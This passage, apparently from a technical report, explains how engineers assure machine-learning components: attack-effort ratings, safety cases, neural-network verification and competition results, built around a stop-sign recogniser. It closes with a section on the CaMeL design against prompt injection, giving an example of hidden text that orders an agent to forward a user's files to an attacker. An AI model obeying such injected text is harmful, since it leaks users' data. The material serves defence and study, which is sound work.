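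The image defences of 2018 show another way a control can fail. Attacks that follow gradients work well on ordinary classifiers, so testers who used an ordinary classifier as a control would have estimated a high *q*₁. The same attacks did much worse against defended classifiers, even though these were almost as easy to fool. A better control for the stop-sign recogniser would be a copy with the new defence and a deliberately planted weakness. Testers could then see whether their attack finds the weakness despite the defence.

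### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers can also ask how much work a successful attack takes. Security laboratories do this under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating products such as smartcards and operating systems. They rate each attack by how much time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment the attacker needs. The combined rating is called the attack potential. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's certification body, lists five categories of attack potential: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

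At level AVA_VAN.4, the laboratory judges whether the product resists an attacker with Moderate potential. The evaluators must methodically examine all the design documents and search public sources, including conference papers and university theses. They list possible weaknesses, write tests in enough detail for other evaluators to repeat, attack the product, and report how much effort they spent. The product fails if they find a weakness that an attacker with less than High potential could exploit. If exploiting a weakness takes High potential or more, they report it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

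AVA_VAN.5 applies the same procedure to attackers with High potential. AVA_VAN.2 covers only attackers with Basic potential, and its search is less structured. According to FMV, evaluators at AVA_VAN.2 do not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more, and they have to report residual vulnerabilities only from Enhanced-Basic, the next category up. A buyer therefore cannot conclude from an empty list of residual vulnerabilities that an attacker with Moderate potential would fail.

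A pass means that the evaluators searched to the prescribed depth and found no attack that could be exploited within the stated effort. It applies to one version of the product, in one configuration and in the environment its documents describe, and it includes no estimate of how likely an attack is. Evaluators may dismiss a weakness because locked doors keep attackers away from the product. This is reasonable for a server but would not help a car maker, because anyone can reach a stop sign beside a public road. Evaluators also leave weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms out of the vulnerability analysis.

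Effort ratings, like measured robustness, err toward overstating security, because evaluators know only the easiest attack they found, and somebody else may find an easier one. A rating can also go out of date. In Anderson's example, an insurers' laboratory may require a high-security lock to withstand ten minutes of picking. Ten years later, better picks may open the same lock in two or three minutes, and attackers may use bumping, which the test never covered. Anderson reports that German laboratories have been willing to withdraw certificates as attacks improved, while American ones have been reluctant, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. When evaluators combine products that have already passed, the Common Criteria require them to look again at an old weakness if new technology has clearly made it much easier to exploit.

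Somebody who spends a month designing a sticker that fools a car's recogniser can share the design with anyone who has a printer, and it can then be used against every car with the same recogniser. A burglar, by contrast, has to pick each lock separately. Car makers should therefore compare the effort of designing an attack with what an attacker could gain from all those cars. A resistance rating that is ample for one door may be too low for a fleet.

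The result also depends on who pays the testers. Under the Common Criteria the vendor pays, which Anderson says encourages vendors to look for the least demanding laboratory. To counteract this, laboratories risk losing their licences if they are too lenient. He contrasts this with an arrangement that the American nuclear weapons programme introduced and NASA later adopted for manned space flight. The customer hires a competitor of the system's developer and pays it according to the number of bugs it finds.

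The 2022 revision of the standards behind the Common Criteria allows two approaches, which ISO/IEC (2022) calls attack-based and specification-based evaluation. Attack-based evaluation suits a learned recogniser better, because its developers have examples in place of the usual specification. A car maker might give each of three teams a car, a printer and a month to find a hand-sized sticker that makes the car run a stop sign in daylight. Suppose that each team, working independently, would succeed two times in three if the recogniser is unsafe, and never if it is safe. If all three fail, the odds that the recogniser is unsafe fall by a factor of 27. If a new program later lets anyone do a month of this work in an afternoon, the maker will have to hire the teams again.

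## Safety arguments for accidental failures

When a car has approached a few thousand stop signs without missing one, engineers can use that result to support a claim of a very low failure rate only if they already have good reasons to trust the design. They set out those reasons in a safety case, which covers one use of a system in one environment. A car maker that sells the same car in Arizona and Norway has to show that the argument holds in both places.

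### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers in many industries draw safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which mainly uses six shapes. The main claim is at the top, and arrows lead down through smaller claims to the evidence.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The recogniser reports stop signs early enough |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way engineers divide a claim into smaller ones | Treat the camera and the map separately |
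| Solution | Circle | Evidence | Results of a winter's road tests |
| Context | Rounded box | Conditions and definitions | Daylight, up to 50 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that this argument does not support | The brakes work |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Why 40 metres is early enough |

The next table lays out a hypothetical argument for the stop-sign car, from its top claim down to the evidence. The car stops if either the recogniser or a stored map indicates a stop sign.

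| Claim | Context and assumptions | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car drives through fewer than one stop sign in a million | Context: daylight, one country, up to 50 km/h, snow over no more than a fifth of the sign. Assumptions: the brakes work; camera and map fail independently | Claims 2 and 3 |
| 2. The recogniser reports the sign at least 40 metres before the stop line on all but one in 1,000 approaches | Context: one type of camera at one height. Assumption: the lens is clean | Claims 4, 5 and 6 |
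| 3. The map contains all but one in 1,000 stop signs | Assumption: the car receives every monthly update | A survey of 3,000 randomly chosen signs, all of them on the map |
| 4. Forty metres is early enough | Assumption: the road has enough grip for the car to slow by 3 metres per second every second | Braking trials |
| 5. The training and test pictures cover the conditions in claim 1 | Assumption: the labels are right | A count of pictures for each condition |
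| 6. The recogniser achieves the rate in claim 2 on approaches that are new to it | Assumption: the test approaches are independent and resemble later use | 3,000 approaches without a miss, over many days and places |

Claim 1 follows from claims 2 and 3 because one in 1,000 times one in 1,000 is one in a million. For claim 4, suppose the software needs half a second to react. At 50 km/h the car covers about 7 metres in that time and then needs about 32 metres to stop. The assumption about the brakes needs support elsewhere in the safety case for the whole car.

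The 3,000 clean approaches are weak evidence if the pictures or the requirement are wrong. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) therefore marks six places where the main argument needs a second argument about confidence: the description of the environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. In one example, a system has failed on pedestrians pushing bicycles, so the developers require enough pictures of such people in the training set and analyse the set to show that it contains them.

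### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* supplies argument patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks for engineers to fill in. The first version, from 2021, divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in that stage's pattern with what they have produced, and the completed patterns make up the safety case for the learned component.

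| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Pattern and its main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | Scoping: the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | Requirements: the model as developed satisfies the component's requirements |
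| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements with a justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking them | Data: the data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | Learning: the development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model's requirements; verification data; the model | Verification results and log | Verification: the model satisfies each requirement |
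| 6. Deployment | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its surroundings; the model; scenarios from use | A log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results | Deployment: the requirements still hold once the component is in the system |

The scoping pattern includes an explicit assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system gave the component the right requirements. If nobody has noticed that a car can come to a stop sign on a bend, the remaining five stages will not correct the oversight.

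In the second stage, engineers turn a requirement about the road into one that they can measure on a model. If the camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide appears about 39 pixels wide at 40 metres, so the model has to find signs of that size. The requirements must cover performance and robustness, meaning that the model still works on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. They should also reflect the harm that each error could do. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph.

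The data requirements in the third stage cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. AMLAS illustrates completeness with a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Few developers could collect pictures of them all, so developers have to identify the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. Accuracy depends partly on how the data are labelled. In one study of retinal scans, a model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced the majority vote of three specialists with labels the specialists had agreed on after discussion. The guidance's example of poor balance is a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

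Developers train candidate models on the development data, compare them on the internal test data and record their reasons for choosing one. A separate team then verifies the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. This team looks for realistic conditions that could make the model fail, including rare combinations such as fog, rain and ice with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. The data stays secret because developers could otherwise train the model to handle the difficult pictures without fixing the wider weakness. The team must check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both.

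In the last stage, engineers install the model, test the complete system and arrange to monitor whether their assumptions hold during use. If they developed a recogniser to work in daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. They also predict the model's errors and design the system to tolerate them. For example, the car can keep a pedestrian in its record of the road when the detector misses them for a few frames. If there is a failure at any stage, the team may return to an earlier one to collect more data or change the requirements.

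The patterns show which claims engineers need, but not how much evidence is enough for each. The first version also leaves some claims for others to develop, such as the claim that the computer used in testing resembles the one in the car.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from this shortage of criteria for evidence. He writes the safety requirement as a contract:

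for every input *i*, *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *A* stands for the assumptions about the conditions of use, *M*(*i*) is the system's output and *G* is the guarantee. For the stop-sign car, the contract means that in daylight, with little snow on the sign, the recogniser reports the sign at least 40 metres before the line. Engineers cannot prove this for every input to a realistic system, so they set a minimum probability, *AC*, instead:

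P(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

For claim 2, *AC* is 0.999. Engineers can support this condition with four categories of evidence.

1. **Measured failure rate.** They test the whole system on a sample of inputs and count the failures.
2. **Weaknesses of the model.** They find out which errors the model makes, which conditions trigger them, whether they come singly or in runs, and how small a change in the input can cause one.
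3. **Measures during operation.** They show what share of the remaining errors the system catches in use, for example by comparing the camera with radar or rejecting objects that move impossibly fast.
4. **Measures during design.** They show that better training data, another type of model or narrower conditions of use make errors less likely.

Burton expects no single category to be enough. A measured failure rate depends on which inputs the testers chose, and knowing the model's weaknesses helps them choose better ones. Knowing how errors occur also shows which errors a check can catch. If the recogniser misses a sign in scattered single frames, the software can fill the gaps from neighbouring frames, but this does not help if the recogniser misses the sign for three seconds in a row.

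Developers can also trade one category of failure for another. Suppose they lower the confidence score at which the recogniser reports a sign. Misses fall from four to one per 1,000 approaches, but false reports rise from two to ten per 1,000 junctions. If a later check removes 90% of the false reports, one per 1,000 junctions remains, and both rates are lower than before. Burton notes that missed objects are often harder to catch in operation than false ones, which is a reason to design the model to miss as few as possible. The developers would still have to measure how many genuine signs the check rejects, because each one becomes a new miss.

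Engineers must still take an inductive step from the evidence to the claim about the road. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" that they should make as small as possible. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a follow-up from his institute, examines why numbers alone cannot justify it. Statistics can give a confidence interval for the recogniser's failure rate on a set of pictures, but engineers must rely partly on judgement to decide whether the set includes everything that matters and whether they have understood what causes the failures.

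The paper illustrates this with a pedestrian detector. Engineers may add a check that recognises unusual inputs, on which the model is likely to be wrong. To measure how well the check works, they need a definition of "unusual", which depends on a complete description of usual inputs. They also need examples of unusual inputs, which are rare. They may not know how many of the detector's failures such inputs cause, so even a precise result, such as "the check catches 95% of unusual pictures", could have little bearing on safety.

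The paper concludes that a convincing argument needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative reasoning, and that engineers must keep revising it after the system enters service. Where they cannot define the inputs well enough, it recommends simplifying the task. For example, the car could avoid every obstacle, so that nobody has to define what counts as a pedestrian. The paper is theoretical and does not measure whether such arguments predict accidents. It reported in 2023 that the industry had not agreed on which methods were sufficient.

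### Guards around a component that nobody can explain

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that evidence about the model can support very high confidence. Engineers who assure conventional critical software show that the requirements make the system safe, that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything extra in the program does no harm. At each step they need reasons that hold in all circumstances. They can explain why a line of code applies the brakes, but nobody can explain in comparable detail why a recogniser's millions of weights should give the right answer for a new picture. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge recent progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it well short of what assurance requires.

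They therefore base the argument on the architecture around the learned component. The simplest architecture adds a guard, a conventional program that checks the system's behaviour and overrides it when necessary. For instance, a learned controller may fly a drone while an ordinary navigation system keeps the drone inside a permitted area. The safety case can rely on the guard as long as leaving the area is the only danger.

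For the stop-sign car, a guard could combine satellite positioning with the stored map and slow the car whenever it approaches a known stop line too fast. Engineers could understand such a program completely, but it would not react to a sign newer than the map. Automatic emergency braking could also serve as a guard, but the American Automobile Association found in tests that current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against the sideways collisions at intersections that stop signs are meant to prevent.

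A guard can check the car's planned actions against the car's record of the road. If the recogniser has left a stop sign out of that record, the guard will approve driving on. Engineers could give the guard a second recogniser with a different design and different training data. If each recogniser missed one sign in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same sign only once in 100 million signs. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic, because some scenes are hard for any recogniser and engineers cannot feasibly confirm that the errors are as independent as the calculation requires.

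The software that combines several sensors can also fail. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and "other", and never established where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby say developers now use better ways of combining sensors, but nobody knows how to assure them.

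Diversity between systems can be useful as one layer of defence. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that intervenes if both fail. Only the shutdown system needs very high assurance. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. A car could use a second learned system to prevent most dangerous situations, so that a crude but well-understood emergency guard rarely has to act. The comparison is imperfect because all three layers in a nuclear plant use conventional software, and a reactor's temperature is much easier to measure than the state of a road junction.

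Engineers can make the guards' task easier in two further ways. They can check lesser claims during operation, such as a claim that the car keeps a metre away from pedestrians, and treat repeated violations as an early warning. In the stop-sign car, they could count how often the camera and the map disagree. They can also divide the conditions of use into narrow domains, with a guard for each. The guard might be radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and cautious speed control on a motorway. The car then needs a reliable way to detect its current domain, which Bloomfield and Rushby think may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

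### Assuring the model as well

The alternative is to assure the model itself through careful training, testing and analysis, and most AMLAS stages take this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work, but object that it often neglects how serious the possible harm is and how much confidence that harm requires. They see a continuum between the two approaches. An assurance case can give the learned component no credit, full credit or something in between.

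Engineers need both approaches when the guard must also perceive the world. A guard without machine learning can recognise only crude features of the road, so it will miss some dangers and sometimes brake unnecessarily. A guard with machine learning can do better, but engineers then have to assure a second learned component. They can give it an easier task. The main system must distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, while the guard could treat both as objects to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitive that the simpler system should be more trustworthy, but consider this hard to demonstrate.

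They roughly label assurance as "weak" if it can support a failure rate of about one in 1,000, "modest" for one in a million and "strong" for one in a billion. In the invented argument, road tests of a practical length could support the weak level for the recogniser. The map, the guards and the limits on speed and weather would have to provide the rest of the assurance.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers aim for much stronger arguments, in the form of quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

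For the stop-sign car, the specification could require the car to stop before the line. The world model would describe braking, tire grip, and how signs, weather and light produce the camera's images. The proof would cover every situation the model describes, including ones no test driver has encountered.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative. They regard building accurate models of the world as the fundamental problem in assuring AI. For example, nobody has an exact mathematical description of how snow changes a picture of a road sign, and a proof that relies on a wrong model does not protect anyone on the road.

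Supporters can reply that the model does not have to be exact. The framework accepts bounds on the probability of harm instead of certainty, and a cautious model can include more possibilities than the real world does. But if the model allows snow to hide any sign completely, a camera-based car can satisfy the specification only by slowing down at every junction where a sign might be. The guarantee would be sound, but few people would buy such a car. A useful guarantee needs a model that rules out most of what snow could conceivably do, and engineers would have to support those restrictions with observations. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later started a research programme on the approach, *Safeguarded AI*, under Dalrymple's direction.

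### How safety cases fail

A safety case can look complete and still miss the main danger. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, and that the design had contained this danger for decades. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had missed the flaw in their recent safety case for the fleet, which was the best opportunity to find it.

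Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and left many hazards unresolved. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. But by Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, even 30 years without a failure would on its own give only about even odds of another 30. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that the equipment's operators help to write and can understand.

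Confirmation bias can weaken a safety case even when its writers are diligent. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warned that engineers asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) offers little protection against this bias, because a neat diagram can contain a step that does not follow.

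Engineers can check a safety argument by searching for defeaters, which are reasons it might be wrong. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) distinguishes defeaters that contradict a claim, those that discredit the evidence and those that break the inference from the evidence to the claim. Engineers record each defeater they find, then either show that it does not apply or change the design. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong assurance case to be indefeasible, which means that no new information should overturn its main claim. Since nobody can list every defeater, reviewers have to judge when the search has gone far enough. Reviewers who did not write the case will probably find more defeaters.

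The invented argument for the stop-sign car has at least one defeater of each kind. Claim 4 assumes good grip, but snow on the sign probably means snow on the road. If the car can slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 55 metres to stop, so recognising the sign at 40 metres is too late. Engineers could lower the speed limit for snowy conditions. Otherwise, the recogniser has to find signs from farther away, where they are only 28 pixels wide, and engineers must repeat the tests at that distance.

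The evidence for claim 6 is 3,000 approaches without a recorded miss, but the reviewers may have overlooked some misses. The engineers can check for this by placing known misses among the recordings and counting how many the reviewers find.

The step from claims 2 and 3 to claim 1 assumes that the camera and the map fail independently. Most signs missing from the map are new, and many of these stand at roadworks, where they may be smaller, lower or partly hidden by machinery. If the recogniser missed one in 20 unmapped signs, the car would drive through one stop sign in 20,000, which is 50 times the rate in claim 1, even though claims 2 and 3 are both true. To repair the argument with tests alone, the engineers would need about 3,000 approaches to unmapped signs without a miss.

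## Proofs and security arguments against attackers

A sign recogniser may withstand a month of attacks from each of three teams, and a fourth team may then fool it in a day. A mathematical proof can rule this out for a defined set of inputs, because it covers every input in the set, including those no tester has tried. The developers don't have to guess how clever or patient an attacker is, but they do have to decide which changes to a picture the set includes, and an attacker is free to make other changes.

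### Proving that a label cannot change

Let *f* be the recogniser, *x* a picture whose right label is *y*, and *T*(*x*) the set of altered versions that the threat model allows. The recogniser is robust at *x* if

*f*(*x′*) = *y* for every *x′* in *T*(*x*)

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one picture. Most research uses a set in which each colour value in the picture may change by at most a small amount ε:

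*T*(*x*) = all *x′* with |*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

Even this set is far too large to test exhaustively. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If each value may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are more than 10⁵⁸⁶² versions.

A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, works with ranges of input values instead of single pictures. Consider one artificial neuron that computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Let *x*₁ lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and *x*₂ anywhere in [0.1, 0.3]. The smallest possible difference is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [0.1, 0.5]. If this output is the "stop sign" score minus the runner-up's score, it stays positive, so two subtractions are enough to show that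 the label cannot change for any of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

In a real network, the verifier repeats this step layer by layer, and the computed ranges grow wider than the true ones. For example, *x*₁ − *x*₁ is always zero, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives [−0.2, 0.2]. Better verifiers keep a formula for how each neuron depends on the input, so such terms cancel. If a neuron's input might be negative or positive, they can also handle the two cases separately, which is easier because ReLU is a straight line in each. Fifty such neurons could require 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵, which is why verifiers often run out of time.

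A run therefore ends in a proof, a counterexample (an allowed picture that gets the wrong label) or a timeout. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the recogniser labels correctly and the verifier can certify. It can only understate the true robustness, because some timeouts concern pictures that are in fact safe. Accuracy under attack can only overstate it. With *R* as the adversarial risk, the share of pictures that a perfect attacker could spoil,

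certified accuracy ≤ 1 − *R* ≤ accuracy under attack

If a verifier certifies 60% of the pictures and the best attack leaves 70% correctly classified, the true share that stays correct under every allowed change is between 60% and 70%. This range applies only to that set of pictures and changes.

### A certificate that rests on sampling

Randomized smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to a picture many times, ask an ordinary classifier to label each noisy copy, and use the most common label as the answer. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of copies with each label cannot change much.

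Let *p*A be the probability of the most common label, *p*B that of the runner-up, and *s* the standard deviation of the noise. The answer then cannot change for any alteration smaller than

*R* = (*s*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *R* is a distance called the radius, not the adversarial risk as before. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With *s* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

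Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it by sampling, and the certificate depends on a statistical test. By the zero-failure bound, if 299 noisy copies all get the label "stop sign", developers can be 95% confident that *p*A is at least 0.99. If they certify 1,000 pictures at that confidence, up to 50 certificates on average could give too large a radius. They can instead require 99.9% confidence and draw more samples, but the radius grows slowly with the number of samples. At that confidence, even 100,000 copies that all get the same label support a radius of only about 1.9.

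This test's assumptions are better justified than a road test's. The developers draw the noise themselves from a known distribution, so the samples are independent, and an attacker who alters the picture cannot influence the noise. But the test takes a lot of computing time. A car that took 299 samples for each of 30 frames a second would have to run its network almost 9,000 times a second. Noise also makes pictures harder to read, and a higher *s* gives a larger radius but causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

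Randomized smoothing does not depend on the network's inner workings, so it suits networks too large for a verifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5.

### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

Research groups compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, using hardware of equal cost and a time limit for each problem. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the 2026 main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up,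 Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 92%.

A car maker can't read the 94% as the share of road pictures that a verifier could certify, because the problems come from many fields and their proposers choose how hard they are. For one set of small photographs, the proposers removed every picture that a simple method could certify. The best tool, given 100 seconds for each problem, settled 160 of the remaining 200.

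The networks in the 2026 competition range from a few hundred weights to 138 million. Among the smaller ones are 45 networks with about 13,000 weights each, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Three tools settled all 186 problems about them and found that 47 of the required properties did not hold. The largest network is an old image classifier, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of progress unless the size of the input set is also given. The two vision transformers share their basic design with large language models but have only about 70,000 weights each, compared with billions in large language models. Their proposers made them shallow and narrow because the design is so hard to verify.

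Developers can train a network to be easier to certify, and one group of problems in the 2026 competition came from six image classifiers trained this way. Ladner and colleagues report each classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test images, with α,β-CROWN running for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Pictures | Largest change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
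|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step of 255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step of 255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

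In the CIFAR-10 rows, a stronger guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. A classifier trained to withstand changes of eight steps, which a person would barely notice, gets about 43% of unaltered pictures wrong. A car maker could not use a classifier with that error rate, whatever its certificates covered.

The timeouts make the first two rows hard to compare. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but if every picture that timed out were safe, its true robustness would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though the verifier could not prove it within 1,000 seconds per picture.

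#### Errors in the verifier

A proof from a verifier can be trusted only as far as the verifier itself. In a 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 of these answers because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The winner gave one such answer.

Anyone can expose a false counterexample by feeding the picture to the network and checking the label. False proofs are harder to expose, because somebody has to find a counterexample that the tool wrongly ruled out. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. In one set, the proposers hid counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

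Some entries did not aim for strict proof. One searches for the most extreme outputs it can find and reports that a property holds if these stay within the limits. Its developer describes this method as high-confidence but unsound. Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the chip in a car rounds at every step. An input close to the boundary between two labels may get either label, depending on the software version. To account for this, a certificate has to cover the network as the car will run it, including the rounding.

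### Changes outside the certified set

Most certificates don't cover stickers. A red pixel on a stop sign might have the colour values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a white sticker changes them all to 1. The distance for that one pixel is √(0.04 + 0.81 + 0.81), or about 1.29, which already exceeds the radius of 1.16. Certificates that limit the change in each value don't cover the sticker either, since going from 0.1 to 1 is a change of about 230 steps out of 255. Neither kind of certificate shows whether the sticker would fool the recogniser.

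The competition's traffic-sign problems have this limit. They use three compact networks that sort pictures of German signs into 43 classes, and they allow each value in a picture to change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps. Each network has three photographs, so the 45 problems cover nine starting points. With no attacker involved, one of the networks correctly labels 96% of German test signs, but only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones.

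A certificate can cover stickers if the threat model includes them. Levine and Feizi proposed one method in 2020. The recogniser labels each narrow vertical strip of the picture separately, and the strips vote. Suppose a picture is 64 pixels wide and a four-pixel-wide strip starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge. A sticker five pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, all eight switch their votes from "stop sign" to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 16. If "stop sign" leads by 45 votes to 12, no single sticker of that width can overturn the result, whatever its colour or pattern. Two such stickers could cut the lead of 33 by at most 32, but three could overturn it. The method also limits the recogniser to strips, each of which shows much less than the whole sign.

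Changes to what an image shows, such as viewpoint or weather, are harder to define than changes to its pixels. Moving the camera a metre to the left changes almost every pixel in a photograph of a stop sign, but the sign is still a stop sign. One set of problems in the competition, for robots that recognise objects in a room, defines these changes by camera position. It covers shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between two camera frames. Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the proof covers every version that network can generate. Engineers could try the same with snow, but they would have to show that the second network generates realistic snow.

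The gap between the proof and the threat is even wider for text. In one set of problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny classifier labels the list, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Each box in these problems encloses the lists produced by several rewordings of a sentence. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives every list in the box the same label. But a rewording that nobody thought of may land outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

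Instead of altering the pictures, an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in the training data, shine a laser into the camera, tamper with the stored map, or saw the sign off its post. A label can also be wrong even when a certificate guarantees that it will not change. For example, the model that mistook a red KFC octagon for a stop sign might have a very large certified radius for that label.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

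When nobody can prove that a model will resist an attack, engineers can try to prove that a fooled model will do little harm. This approach is most developed for agents built on language models, as a protection against prompt injections in the emails, files and web pages they read.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which is designed on the assumption that a model may obey hostile text it reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to send Bob the minutes of Tuesday's meeting, when the agent has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes.

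1. A first model sees the user's request and none of the notes. It writes a short program: find the minutes, find Bob's address in the notes, send the minutes to that address.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It cannot use any tools, so it cannot send, delete or open anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
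4. Before each action the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. One rule might be that a document may go only to people who already have access to it, unless the user approves.

A hidden order in the notes to forward all the user's files to Eve has no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the notes and it has no such step. Eve might instead trick the second model into returning her address as Bob's. The program would then try to send her the minutes, but the policy would stop the message because her address is not on the list of permitted readers.

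The guarantee is that untrusted text, however persuasive, cannot add actions to the program or send data anywhere the policy forbids. This depends on several assumptions. The user's own request must be clean, which it is not if the user pastes in a paragraph from a hostile website. The interpreter must have no exploitable bugs. Somebody must have written the right policy for every tool and labelled the data correctly. When the interpreter asks for approval, the user must read the question, but people who see many such questions tend to click "yes".

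The guarantee does not cover some attacks. If a user asks for a summary of a product review, hostile text in the review may still make the summary praise the product. The system takes no unauthorized action and leaks no data, but the user is misled.

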